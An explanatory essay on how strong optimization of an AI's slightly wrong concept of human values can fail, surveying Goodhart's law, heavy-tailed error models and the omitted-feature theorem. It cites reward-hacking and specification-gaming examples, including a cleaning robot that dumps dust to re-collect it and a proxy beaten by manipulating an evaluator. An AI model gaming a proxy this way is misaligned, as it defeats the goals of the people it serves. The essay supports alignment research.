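# How strong optimization can turn small differences between an AI's concepts and human concepts into large failures

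## The worry and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Several alignment plans rely on the hope that a capable AI, simply by learning to predict the world, will come to divide it into concepts much as people do. Its designers could then pick out one of those concepts, such as human values, and set the system to pursue it. But the AI's concept might not match the human one exactly, and a search for whatever scores highest on it might end up where the concept is wrong. A powerful enough search might do so even when the error is small. Three mathematical models, two bodies of experiment on neural networks, one alignment proposal and one argument about the distant future bear on whether this happens, and for which errors.

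### What an abstraction is

An abstraction, or concept, is a summary of a complicated thing that keeps some information and discards the rest. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of describing a mass of atoms as "a tree", which discards the exact positions of its molecules and cells and the pattern of its bark. These details don't matter far from the tree, because the random motion of the air wipes out any faint trace that one cell's position might have left. A natural abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of everything about a thing that stays relevant far away, and it should not depend much on what exactly counts as far.

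Concepts of this sort come in layers. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's research programme by three other researchers, gives the example of a computer running a program. One could in principle track every electron in the chips, but tracking only the voltages gives almost equally good predictions with far fewer variables. For many purposes, one can ignore the voltages too and treat the chip as an idealized logic circuit. Such summaries occasionally leak, meaning that a discarded detail turns out to matter. For example, an overheating chip makes errors that a diagram of its logic would not predict.

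Two learners can have different concepts that both count as "tree". Suppose a model learns from photographs of parks and woodland, and classifies every oak and pine in them as its makers would. It may still classify a bonsai, a banana plant, a plastic Christmas tree or a phone mast shaped like a pine differently, since nothing in the photographs forces the answer a person would give. Any difference between what the model's concept covers and what the human concept covers is a mismatch. Tests on ordinary cases find few mismatches, because the model learned from ordinary cases.

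### The natural abstraction hypothesis and why it appeals

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different learners in the same world learn approximately the same abstractions. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth split it into three parts: for most physical systems, a small summary is enough to predict their effects on things far away; people use these summaries in everyday thought and language; and a wide variety of other learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

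The reasoning is that no learner can track everything, and most learners need to predict similar things. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse has no use for the movement of each hair on the cat, but it does need the cat's position and direction, as would almost anything else that interacted with the cat. The review also notes that slightly different versions of a concept may suit different learners, depending on their values and surroundings, so natural abstractions will have somewhat blurred edges. Defenders of the hypothesis hold that the blur is very small, though not that it is zero.

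The idea appeals to people working on alignment because human values are hard to locate inside a system that models them. Suppose someone had a molecule-level simulation of a crowd of people. It would contain full information about their values, in the sense that it would predict all their behaviour, yet nobody could extract the values and give them to another system as a goal. Wentworth calls the missing step "pointing to" the values. Trained neural networks look easier to work with, because in some of them the concept "tree" corresponds to a single neuron, or to one direction in the activity of a few neurons. If an AI represented human values in a similarly simple way, most of the work of alignment would be done once someone had found that representation.

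A value-targeting plan is any plan to make an AI safe by having it optimize a concept of human values or of what people want. Wentworth's own proposal, to point an AI at the concept it has already learned, is one example. The research group Dovetail sketches a programme in *Convergence of abstractions* that includes another. In that stage, developers would get a system whose picture of the world includes an accurate representation of human values, then build a comparatively simple optimizer around it. Dovetail requires the encoding of the values to be "sufficiently precise" and does not regard the plan as enough on its own.

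Natural selection could not have made humans directly motivated by inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes), because until recently no human had that concept. AI systems, by contrast, plausibly acquire concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in training. According to the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, this difference in timing makes such concepts more likely to shape what the systems are motivated to do, though a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

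Wentworth's best guess, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's early theorists, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to use concepts alien to ours wherever it matters. If that view is right, plans to point an AI at human values fail from the start because the AI has no matching concept to point at. The worry about small differences applies to the more hopeful case, in which the AI has the concept and it is nearly right.

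*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes a position in between. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because similar pressures shaped them, and learners may share concepts for the same kind of reason. Such agreement is real, but it can depend on the learner's design and training. An AI's concept of goodness might then agree with ours in very many directions and still leave gaps that strong optimization could exploit. The essay leaves open whether this is the case.

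### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the worry runs as follows.

1. The AI's concept matches the human concept only approximately.
2. The system searches hard for whatever scores highest on its own concept.
3. The highest scores lie disproportionately in places where the two concepts differ.
4. So the option that the search finds is poor by human standards.

The true goal is what people care about, and the proxy is the approximation of it that the system optimizes. An option's discrepancy is its proxy score minus its true-goal score, so a positive discrepancy means that the proxy overrates the option. Optimization pressure is how strongly a search favours high-scoring options. One way to measure it is to count how many options the search compares when it picks the best one.

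Premise 1 is the easiest to support, though the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models a task that psychologists had given to people, which was to read an abstract noun and list the properties or situations that come to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories (the senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and word association) and checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same nouns. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, no model scored above 0.38 against people, while two groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other. The models relied more on word association than people did and mentioned emotion less. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

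When the researchers instead asked the models to rate words on dimensions stated in the question, most of the gap disappeared. The best models came within about 0.1 of the human level, and on this task larger models did do better. Listing what comes to mind also doesn't directly test what a concept covers. Two people could associate quite different things with "justice" and still agree about which verdicts were unjust. So the experiment shows that the match is imperfect, but it doesn't measure how much models and people would disagree about which cases count as just.

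The study also found that the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Agreement among AI systems is therefore weak evidence that they agree with us, particularly when they have learned from overlapping text. Researchers also dispute the agreement among systems. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes how a team at the Swiss university re-examined an influential claim that models' internal representations align as the models become more capable. The team studied what the similarity scores meant and found a more complex picture. A mathematical model of two learners with almost the same concept tests premise 1 more directly, by showing how much selection a close match can withstand.

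Whether premise 2 holds depends partly on design, since nobody has to build a system that searches without limit for the top score on one concept. Value-targeting plans include such a search on purpose. Wentworth's proposal is therefore the natural test of premises 1 and 2 together, because it includes the hard search and relies on the mismatch being small enough.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Yudkowsky stated most plainly in *Goodhart's Curse*. Call the true values V and the proxy U. An agent that powerfully optimizes U will in effect seek out places where U is higher than V. It needs no malice to do this, because it is only looking for very large values of U, and these are unusually likely to contain an error that makes U too high. A stronger agent searches a larger space, so it has more chances to find an error and can find smaller ones. Yudkowsky conceded that the exact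 conditions for this "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and gave an example to show that they cannot be trivial. An AI that maximized smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, which contain no happiness, but an AI that maximized true happiness would still produce more smiles than there would be otherwise. The best option by one measure can therefore be worthless by the other without the reverse being true, so knowing only that two measures differ is not enough to predict what happens when one of them is maximized.

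Two of the cases test premise 3. One is a mathematical model of picking the highest-scoring option when the score contains random error, and the other is a set of experiments that search for the pictures image classifiers label most confidently. The other three test the step to the conclusion, which concerns how much of the true goal is lost. They are a model of a proxy that omits something people care about, experiments on language models trained against a learned model of human preferences, and the argument that a long future steered by slightly wrong values would be worth little.

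### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

An earlier version of premise 3 comes from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people try to use them for control. People usually state this as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Curse* gives two familiar examples. If regulators require banks to hold a certain level of capital reserves, accountants rearrange the balance sheet until it shows that level, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether the bank is sound. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewarded length whether or not the program needed it.

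In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart can arise from random error alone. When a proxy equals the true goal plus random error, selecting for a high score favors both high true value and errors that inflate the score. For example, suppose an item at auction is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random mistake. The bids are right on average, but the winner probably bid too much. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact measure. They mean only that the winning option's true value falls short of its score, and the option may still be good.

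In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule learned in ordinary weather for predicting storm damage from its readings fails in a hurricane. Sometimes this happens because the rule was a simplification that only worked over the range people had observed, and sometimes because the world itself behaves differently at the extreme.

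Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises a class's marks by altering them. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional and extremal kinds matter most here. Manheim and Garrabrant note that both arise from selection alone, with no intervention and no opponent, and the worry about concepts involves only a search and a score that is slightly off. The other two kinds still matter somewhat, because an AI that acts in the world also intervenes in it, and the kinds often occur together.

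### Two separate questions

Inferring a terrible outcome from a difference in concepts conflates two questions. The first is whether an AI's concept of human values must be almost perfect before anyone can safely have the AI optimize hard for it. The second is which mismatches do harm. A mismatch is exploitable if stronger search for the proxy loses most of the true goal, and benign if the true goal is still largely achieved.

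The tree-spotting program roughly illustrates the difference. Suppose someone tells it to cover a county with as many trees as its budget allows. If its concept wrongly excludes palms, the county gets a forest without palms, which most people would still call a forest. If its concept wrongly includes plastic trees, and these are cheaper than saplings, the county may get only plastic trees. Yet someone checking both concepts against a thousand photographs of real parks might find the first less accurate, since parks contain some palms and very few plastic trees. The damage depends on whether the concept wrongly excludes things or wrongly includes them, and on whether the search can reach cases where the error is large.

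One clear case of a mismatch that stays harmless under strong optimization would show that exact agreement is not always necessary. But it would not help a designer much, because a designer has to know before the search begins whether a system's mismatch is harmless, and ordinary cases, where the AI's concept and the human one agree, are poor evidence of that.

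## Picking the highest-scoring option when the score contains error

Random numbers are enough to study premise 3. In regressional Goodhart, an option's score equals its value under the true goal plus an error, and the question is how good the highest-scoring option is likely to be.

### How a stronger search changes the odds

A number drawn from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws. The largest of a million draws will almost certainly exceed 4, since about 32 of them do on average and the chance that none does is roughly 2 in 100 trillion. A tester who finds nothing extreme in a few hundred typical options therefore learns little about what a search through a million will return.

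A strong search can also turn a tiny change in its goal into a completely different outcome. Suppose we draw random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and pick the one furthest from 0.499. The number 1 is very slightly further away than 0. With ten numbers, the winner is above 0.499 about 51% of the time. This rises to 59% with 100 numbers and 93% with 1,000, and with a million the winner is practically always right next to 1. If we instead pick the number furthest from 0.501, the winner among a million is practically always right next to 0. A test with only ten numbers would make the two goals look interchangeable.

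An error in the score can change which option is chosen without making the outcome much worse. Suppose someone wants a number between 0 and 1 that is as far as possible from 0.499, but a slightly wrong target leads them to pick a number next to 0. They end up about 0.499 away when 0.501 was possible, a loss of less than half a percent. To find out when a wrong score does serious harm, we have to measure how well the chosen option meets the true goal, not just whether the error changed the choice.

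### Four possible outcomes

Each option has a true-goal score, G, and a proxy score, M, which equals G plus the discrepancy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how G changes among the options with the highest M as the cut-off rises from the top tenth to the top thousandth and beyond. A higher cut-off represents a stronger search, since picking the best of a million options is roughly like drawing one from the top millionth.

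Four things can happen as the cut-off rises. There is no Goodhart effect if G and M stay correlated among the top options, however few remain. The effect is benign if that correlation fades but the average G of the selected options keeps rising. It is weak if the average G levels off, so that further search doesn't help but does no harm. It is strong if the average G falls, and if it falls far enough, the mismatch is exploitable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these effects by the correlation alone, so they count as weak some cases in which G rises without limit.

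Bell curves provide the standard example of such a case. Let G and the discrepancy both follow bell curves centred on 0, with variances a and b. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Let c be their covariance, which is positive if the proxy tends to overrate good options and negative if it tends to underrate them. Then for a high cut-off m:

average G among options with M above m ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

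The fraction is constant, so each extra point of score changes the true goal by the same amount. Its numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. If the covariance is positive, so that the proxy tracks the goal at least weakly in ordinary cases, searching harder keeps helping, even if the error depends on the goal. If it is negative, searching harder lowers the goal, but a modest sample of ordinary options would already show the negative correlation.

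The correlation between score and true worth among the top options nevertheless goes to zero as the cut-off rises. A bell curve thins out so quickly that nearly all the scores above a high cut-off are just above it, but the true worth of options with the same score varies as much as it does at lower scores. The ranking of the top options therefore becomes mostly noise, although all of them are excellent.

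### A million options, worked through

Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy is independent of it, with a variance of 0.04. A typical error is then a fifth the size of a typical difference in worth, and the correlation between score and goal is 0.98, which makes the score a very good proxy by everyday standards.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the option with the highest score has on average 98% of the worth of the truly best option. This percentage equals the correlation between score and worth, and it is the same for a million options as for ten. The correlation drops to about 0.84 within the top 1% of options and to about 0.69 within the top millionth, but this barely lowers the worth of the option chosen.

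The next case keeps the variance at 0.04, but the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. On a graph this looks much like a bell curve, but most errors are smaller than before and extreme ones are far more common. The table shows the average true worth of the option that each search picks, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Options compared | Truly best option | Picked with bell-curve errors | Picked with Student-t errors |
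|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.46 | about 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.78 | about 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.77 | about 0.3 |

With 100 options, the change makes hardly any difference. With 10,000, the search still does better than with 100, but it loses about 30% of the available value. With a million, it does much worse than with 100. The winner typically scores about 14, of which its true worth contributes only about 0.3. The largest of a million errors is usually around 13, while hardly any option in a million is truly worth more than 5, so the option with the largest error wins.

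The two proxies have the same average error, variance and correlation with the goal. They differ only in how often they make very large errors.

### Heavy and light tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Student-t distributions and power laws both have heavy tails. In a power law, the chance of exceeding x shrinks like a fixed negative power of x. The bell curve has a light tail.

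Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* why the thickness of the tails matters so much. If a bell-curve variable has passed 4 standard deviations, the chance that it has also passed 5 is less than 1%. Because each further step is so improbable, a high total most likely combines a fairly large goal value with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, going from large to larger is relatively easy, so a very high total usually comes from one enormous component and one ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous component will nearly always be the error.

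They proved two results for errors independent of the goal, which appear again in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In the first, the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger technical sense), and the goal's tail is light enough that the chance of a goal value above t, divided by the chance of an error above t, shrinks faster than 1/t. As the cut-off rises, the average goal value of the selected options returns to the average of all the options. In the second, the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit. The average goal value of the selected options then grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

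Thomas and Kwa call the first outcome catastrophic, by which they mean only that the search ends up doing no better than a random pick. They explained in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that they borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network trained on a second task loses all its ability at the first. With independent errors the search can't do worse than random on average, because at any given size of error a higher score still means the goal is better met. How bad a random pick is depends on the options. A random choice from a shortlist of qualified applicants would be fine. But Thomas and Kwa also consider sampling random strings of 10,000 bits and keeping those that people rate highly as alignment research, and there a random pick would be worthless.

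El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied several error distributions, mostly with the goal's value spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, which lie on the border between heavy-tailed and light-tailed, the goal's average value rises as the search gets stronger and then levels off. If the errors are small, it levels off short of 1 by about the size of the average error. With power-law errors, it rises at first, then drops sharply and ends at one half, the same as without any search.

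During this decline, the finalists with the highest scores tend to be the worse ones. An option of low worth needs a larger error to clear the cut-off. When a power-law error exceeds some amount, it does so by an average margin proportional to that amount, so low-worth options that clear the cut-off tend to clear it by more.

Suppose the goal and the error both follow power laws. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options rises towards 1, and there is no Goodhart effect. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative. The danger of a heavy-tailed error therefore depends on how its tail compares with the goal's.

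El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, the fraction of options kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

No single level of correlation separates safe proxies from unsafe ones. The rule makes most sense for a goal with a ceiling, where even a mild search achieves most of the possible gain. It is much too strict for the example in the table, where it would stop the search at the top fifth. Even with Student-t errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 options there is better than the highest-scoring of 100. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own calculation with two power laws, the damage begins only at about the top one in four million.

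### When the error depends on the goal

The weakest assumption in most of these results is that errors are independent of the goal. Thomas and Kwa say this fails in practice, because a more ambitious plan is likely to have larger effects and also to be harder to evaluate. A review published under their article makes a stronger objection, that random noise is a poor model of what people usually worry about, which is closer to extremal Goodhart. For example, an expert's rating of a research proposal may be a good guide to its quality in most cases, but it might have nothing to do with quality if the proposal manipulates the expert with superhuman skill.

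Light-tailed errors no longer guarantee a good result if they depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the goal follows a standard bell curve. Ordinary options, those within one standard deviation of the average, have bell-curve errors with a variance of 4, and the proxy rates all other options exactly right. If the errors were independent of the goal, a stronger search would find better and better options without limit. In this example, the winner is nearly always an ordinary option with a large error, and its worth never gets much past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation yields 1 because the search still favours the better ordinary options.) Making the proxy perfectly accurate about the best options makes the result worse, because those options no longer get the large positive errors they would need to win.

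The search can also do worse than a random pick, even when the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. Suppose the proxy is exact for every option that does good. For each harmful option, it is equally likely to score far too high or too low by the same amount, and the error grows with the square of the harm. An option worth −10 might then score either 100 or −120. If options truly worth 100 are much rarer than options worth −10, nearly all the options that score 100 are harmful, and raising the cut-off selects options that do more harm.

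El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that this can happen even if the errors are equally small, as measured by variance, at every level of the goal. In their construction, the errors average zero at every level, but their tails become slightly heavier as the options get worse. As the search gets stronger, the average goal value of the options it selects falls without limit, because the search ends up where the error has the heaviest tail, which here is among the worst options.

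Such a fall can be faster when the error has a lighter tail. Suppose the goal value G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x^(k(1 + G)), for x of at least 1. The worst options then have the heaviest tails. Among options that score above a high cut-off m, the average goal value is about 1/(k ln m), so it sinks towards 0, the lowest possible value, as m rises. A larger k makes the tails lighter, but it also increases the advantage that bad options have over good ones at any given score. At a cut-off of 100, the average goal value is about 0.07 if k is 3 and about 0.04 if k is 6.

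The lighter tail also makes such scores much rarer, though. About one option in 14 million scores above 100 when k is 3, compared with about one in 28 trillion when k is 6. For a given number of options compared, the goal falls equally far in both cases. The lighter-tailed proxy fails at a lower score, but reaching that score takes far more search than it would with the heavier tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which the errors come from a mistaken model of the world. A recommendation system suggests content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already consumed. The proxy evaluates each version of the system correctly except that it gives the user's original taste ten times too much weight, and so underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, but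 the version that the proxy ranked highest scored only 986 on the true goal, less than 2% of the best.

This is a more realistic source of error than random noise, but much of the result comes from the formula for satisfaction. A recommendation that exactly matches the user's current taste earns 100,000 points, and one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100. With a peak this sharp, a small mistake about its location loses nearly all the points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. The argument about a long future steered by slightly wrong values depends heavily on whether human values have such narrow peaks, which is a separate question.

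### Whether anyone could find the breaking point in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies this mathematics to general-purpose AI. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained system's objective will always differ somewhat from what its developers want, because nobody can write down human preferences exactly and training never achieves its stated objective perfectly. Developers can avoid a strong Goodhart effect only if this discrepancy has a lighter tail than the goal. But nobody can express the true goal mathematically, so developers can't know the tail of the discrepancy and therefore can't tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that a strong effect is a plausible default and that there should be a principled limit on how hard anyone optimizes such systems.

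El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that their theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Their case for assuming a heavy-tailed discrepancy by default rests on a further argument, that the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This makes a heavy tail plausible, but it doesn't show that the discrepancy's tail is heavier than the goal's, which could also be heavy. They also discuss a related possibility, which they call speculative. If the proxy never gives extremely high scores, an option that it hugely overrates must be extremely bad. The danger would then depend mostly on whether terrible outcomes are more extreme than wonderful ones.

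People can judge the worth of particular options without having a formula for it, and can compare their judgements with the proxy's scores, so the tail is not completely unknowable. Kwa and colleagues investigated tails less directly, by measuring the scores of two reward models, the learned scoring systems used to train chatbots. They found the scores mostly light-tailed, and also proved that if the errors were heavy-tailed, a penalty for straying from the original model wouldn't guarantee a good result. In the example with a million options, a thousand careful checks would probably be enough to tell the two proxies apart. With Student-t errors, about three of the thousand scores would be wrong by more than 1 in either direction, with a 96% chance of seeing at least one, while with bell-curve errors there would almost certainly be none.

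Such a test works only if the extreme errors are of the same kind as the moderate ones, so that a sample contains some sign of them. Suppose a proxy scores nearly every option correctly but overrates one in 100,000 by 20 points. A thousand random checks would miss the problem 99% of the time, so Maier and colleagues have a good point here. Checking the options the search picks would be more informative, if people could still judge them reliably.

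A limit on optimization would help in some of these cases. In the table, stopping at 100 options gets close to the best result the Student-t proxy can deliver and avoids the collapse at a million. But if nobody knows where the breaking point is, nobody can be sure that a particular limit is below it. A lower limit makes failure less likely, but the mathematics alone doesn't determine how low it should be.

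The average size of a proxy's error doesn't determine whether optimization can exploit it. The proxy that overrates one option in 100,000 has an average squared error of 0.004, a tenth of the bell-curve proxy's. Among a million options it overrates about ten, and one of those ten gets the highest score. That option's true worth averages about 1.5, when 4.86 was available. This proxy therefore loses more than two thirds of the attainable value, while the bell-curve proxy loses 2% despite its larger average error.

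## A concept that leaves out something people care about

Even without random error, a proxy can go wrong by capturing most of what people care about exactly but leaving one thing out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, which is bad if people care about one of them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

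In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model in which this happens. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth later re-examined what the model proves and replaced its main assumption.

### Why the missing feature goes to its minimum

In the model, the state of the world is a list of n numbers. Each number measures a feature that people care about, such as health or leisure, and more is always better. The true value of a state depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only k of them and rises whenever one of those k rises. The remaining features are called "unmentioned".

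Raising any feature uses up part of a fixed supply of resources, and each feature has a lowest possible value, called its floor. The optimizer starts from the present state and moves through states within these limits until the proxy is as high as it can get. The model includes no assumptions about the route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every feature its objective leaves out has its lowest possible value in that state.

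1. Suppose the optimizer has settled on a state in which some unmentioned feature is above its floor.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on this feature, and some of the budget becomes free.
3. Spend the freed budget on a small increase in a feature that the proxy does include. The proxy goes up.
4. So the first state did not have the highest possible proxy score, and the optimizer would not have settled there.

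The argument applies to each omitted feature separately, so optimizing a proxy that includes 999 out of 1,000 features still reduces the last one to its minimum. The argument involves no random error, so it doesn't matter whether any error has a heavy tail.

### An example with two features

Neth's example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty. Neither feature can go below 0, and a state is affordable if

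2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state within the budget splits it equally, with 2^x = 2^y = 10. Both features are then about 3.32, and the true value is about 6.64. The state with the highest proxy score has y = 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

Suppose the world starts with both features at 3, and the optimizer lowers y only when it needs the budget.

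| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare budget spent on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of y given up | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Three units given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. Then each unit of y given up yields less x, until the last unit yields only 0.08 units of x. The optimizer still gives it up, because the proxy includes x but not y. The discrepancy, the proxy minus the true value, equals −y here, so it is largest where y is at its minimum. The search ends at that point, as expected from premise 3.

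If both features start at 2 instead, the world's true value starts at 4. The optimizer reaches the same final state, with a true value of 4.25, so people end up slightly better off. The same amount of optimization on the same proxy can therefore help or harm people, depending on where the world starts.

### Compactness, and two objections to it

The theorem only says where the unmentioned features end up. It doesn't say that this is bad, since people might lose little or even gain overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition under which the damage can become as large as one likes. Neth calls their condition Compactness:

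*For every level of true value, the states that are at least that good and also affordable (ignoring the floors) form a compact set.*

Here, a compact set is one that includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world worse than the chosen level. This tends to be true when features have diminishing returns or need ever more resources to increase.

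Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that Compactness is equivalent to this guarantee: for any proxy that omits a feature and any level of true value, however low, optimization ends at or below that level if an omitted feature can fall far enough. The two-feature example satisfies Compactness. If y could fall to −10 instead of only to 0, the optimizer would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 units of x, and the true value would drop from 4.25 to about −5.7.

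Neth also gives an example without Compactness. True value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5. The optimizer can trade each unit of x for one unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Wherever the floors are, the state with the highest proxy score is also the best state, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm.

Neth's first objection is that Compactness is too weak to show that optimization does harm. Compactness shows only that the harm would be great if the floors were low, and they may not be. The world that starts with both features at 2 satisfies Compactness, yet optimizing the proxy makes that world better, because y can't fall below 0.

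Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. Every feasible state is at least as good as that limit, and without the floors the feasible states extend forever. But an omission can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, Neth rescales the true value x + y to between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)). This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the proxy still leads to the same inferior corner, but Compactness now fails.

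Both objections succeed. Whether an omission makes the world worse depends on where the floors are and where the world starts, and Compactness takes neither into account.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. In both, a possible state is one that is affordable and respects the floors. The weaker condition is Minimal Balance:

*In every possible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.*

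Minimal Balance is easy to accept, since it requires only that the best possible state have more than the minimum of at least one feature the proxy leaves out. If it holds, optimizing the proxy never produces the best possible state, because it pushes all of those features to their minimums. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed sum, where a good settlement wouldn't leave all the absent parties with nothing.

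But Minimal Balance implies very little about the size of the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If no feature can go below 0, the best possible total is 20. Optimizing a proxy that includes two of the features gives a total of 14.1, and including three gives 17.3. Minimal Balance holds in these cases, and it also holds with 100 features of this kind, where leaving one out would lower the total by only 0.5%.

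The stronger condition, Actual Balance, compares the result with the present:

*Some unmentioned feature is above its floor in the starting state, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state.*

This implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimized anything. This conclusion holds in the two-feature world when both features start at 3, because no state with y at 0 has a true value above 4.25. It fails when both start at 2.

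Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department might accept slightly less significant papers in order to publish more of them, but no number of papers would make up for a total lack of significance.

The condition is much less plausible when there is a lot of room for improvement. Suppose the budget in the two-feature example is 1,000 instead of 20. The best possible true value is then about 17.9. Optimizing x alone reaches only about 10, but this is still far better than the starting value of 6. If an AI could make the world enormously richer, people might lose one feature completely and still be better off than today.

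That conclusion depends on adding the features together. If the true value were x times y, any state with y at 0 would be worth nothing, however large the budget. Actual Balance is therefore plausible for things that the rest of life depends on, and doubtful for things people value but could replace.

Both conditions depend only on how states rank. Neth counts this as an advantage because it assumes less about how precisely anyone can measure value, but it also means the conditions can't distinguish a small loss from a disaster. When Neth's formula squeezes true value into the range from 0 to 1, the best state scores 0.999 and the proxy's final state scores 0.986. Both conditions still hold for the world that starts with both features at 3, yet the mismatch is benign on this scale. Neth measures the loss by subtracting the final true value from either the best possible value or the starting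 value. On the original scale, these losses are 2.4 and 1.75.

### A concept with a missing dimension

The model applies directly to concepts, because a learned concept can track most of what the human concept tracks but leave out a dimension. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard example, a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The robot earns the most reward by dumping dust on the floor and sweeping it up again, because its description of the task includes dust collected but not dust added.

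Suppose a model's concept of a healthy forest includes tree cover, growth and freedom from disease, but not variety of species. The healthy forests in its training data usually had many species too, so it judges nearly every forest in that data as an ecologist would. If someone then has it produce as much healthy forest as possible on a fixed budget, and planting a mix of species costs more, the result will be a plantation of one species. The optimization drops variety to save money, since the model's concept doesn't include it.

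The same omission is harmless in several situations:

- **Keeping the feature is free.** If mixed seed costs the same as a single species, giving up variety frees no money, and step 2 of the proof fails. But the optimizer has no reason to preserve variety either, so the outcome depends on chance or habit.
- **The feature is already at its floor.** Nothing grows on bare mine waste, so planting a single species there destroys no variety. People gain a forest, though not the best one they could have had.
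- **The feature comes as a by-product.** Shade-loving mosses may arrive with the trees whether or not anyone counts them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, note that in their related model, aspects of quality that nobody evaluates can "free-ride" on effort spent on correlated ones. This reduces the neglect but doesn't end it unless the correlation is perfect.
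- **The proxy only asks for enough.** The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is less obvious when the target variables need only take plausible values. In the two-feature example, a system that needed x to reach just 3.5 could do so with y still at 3.

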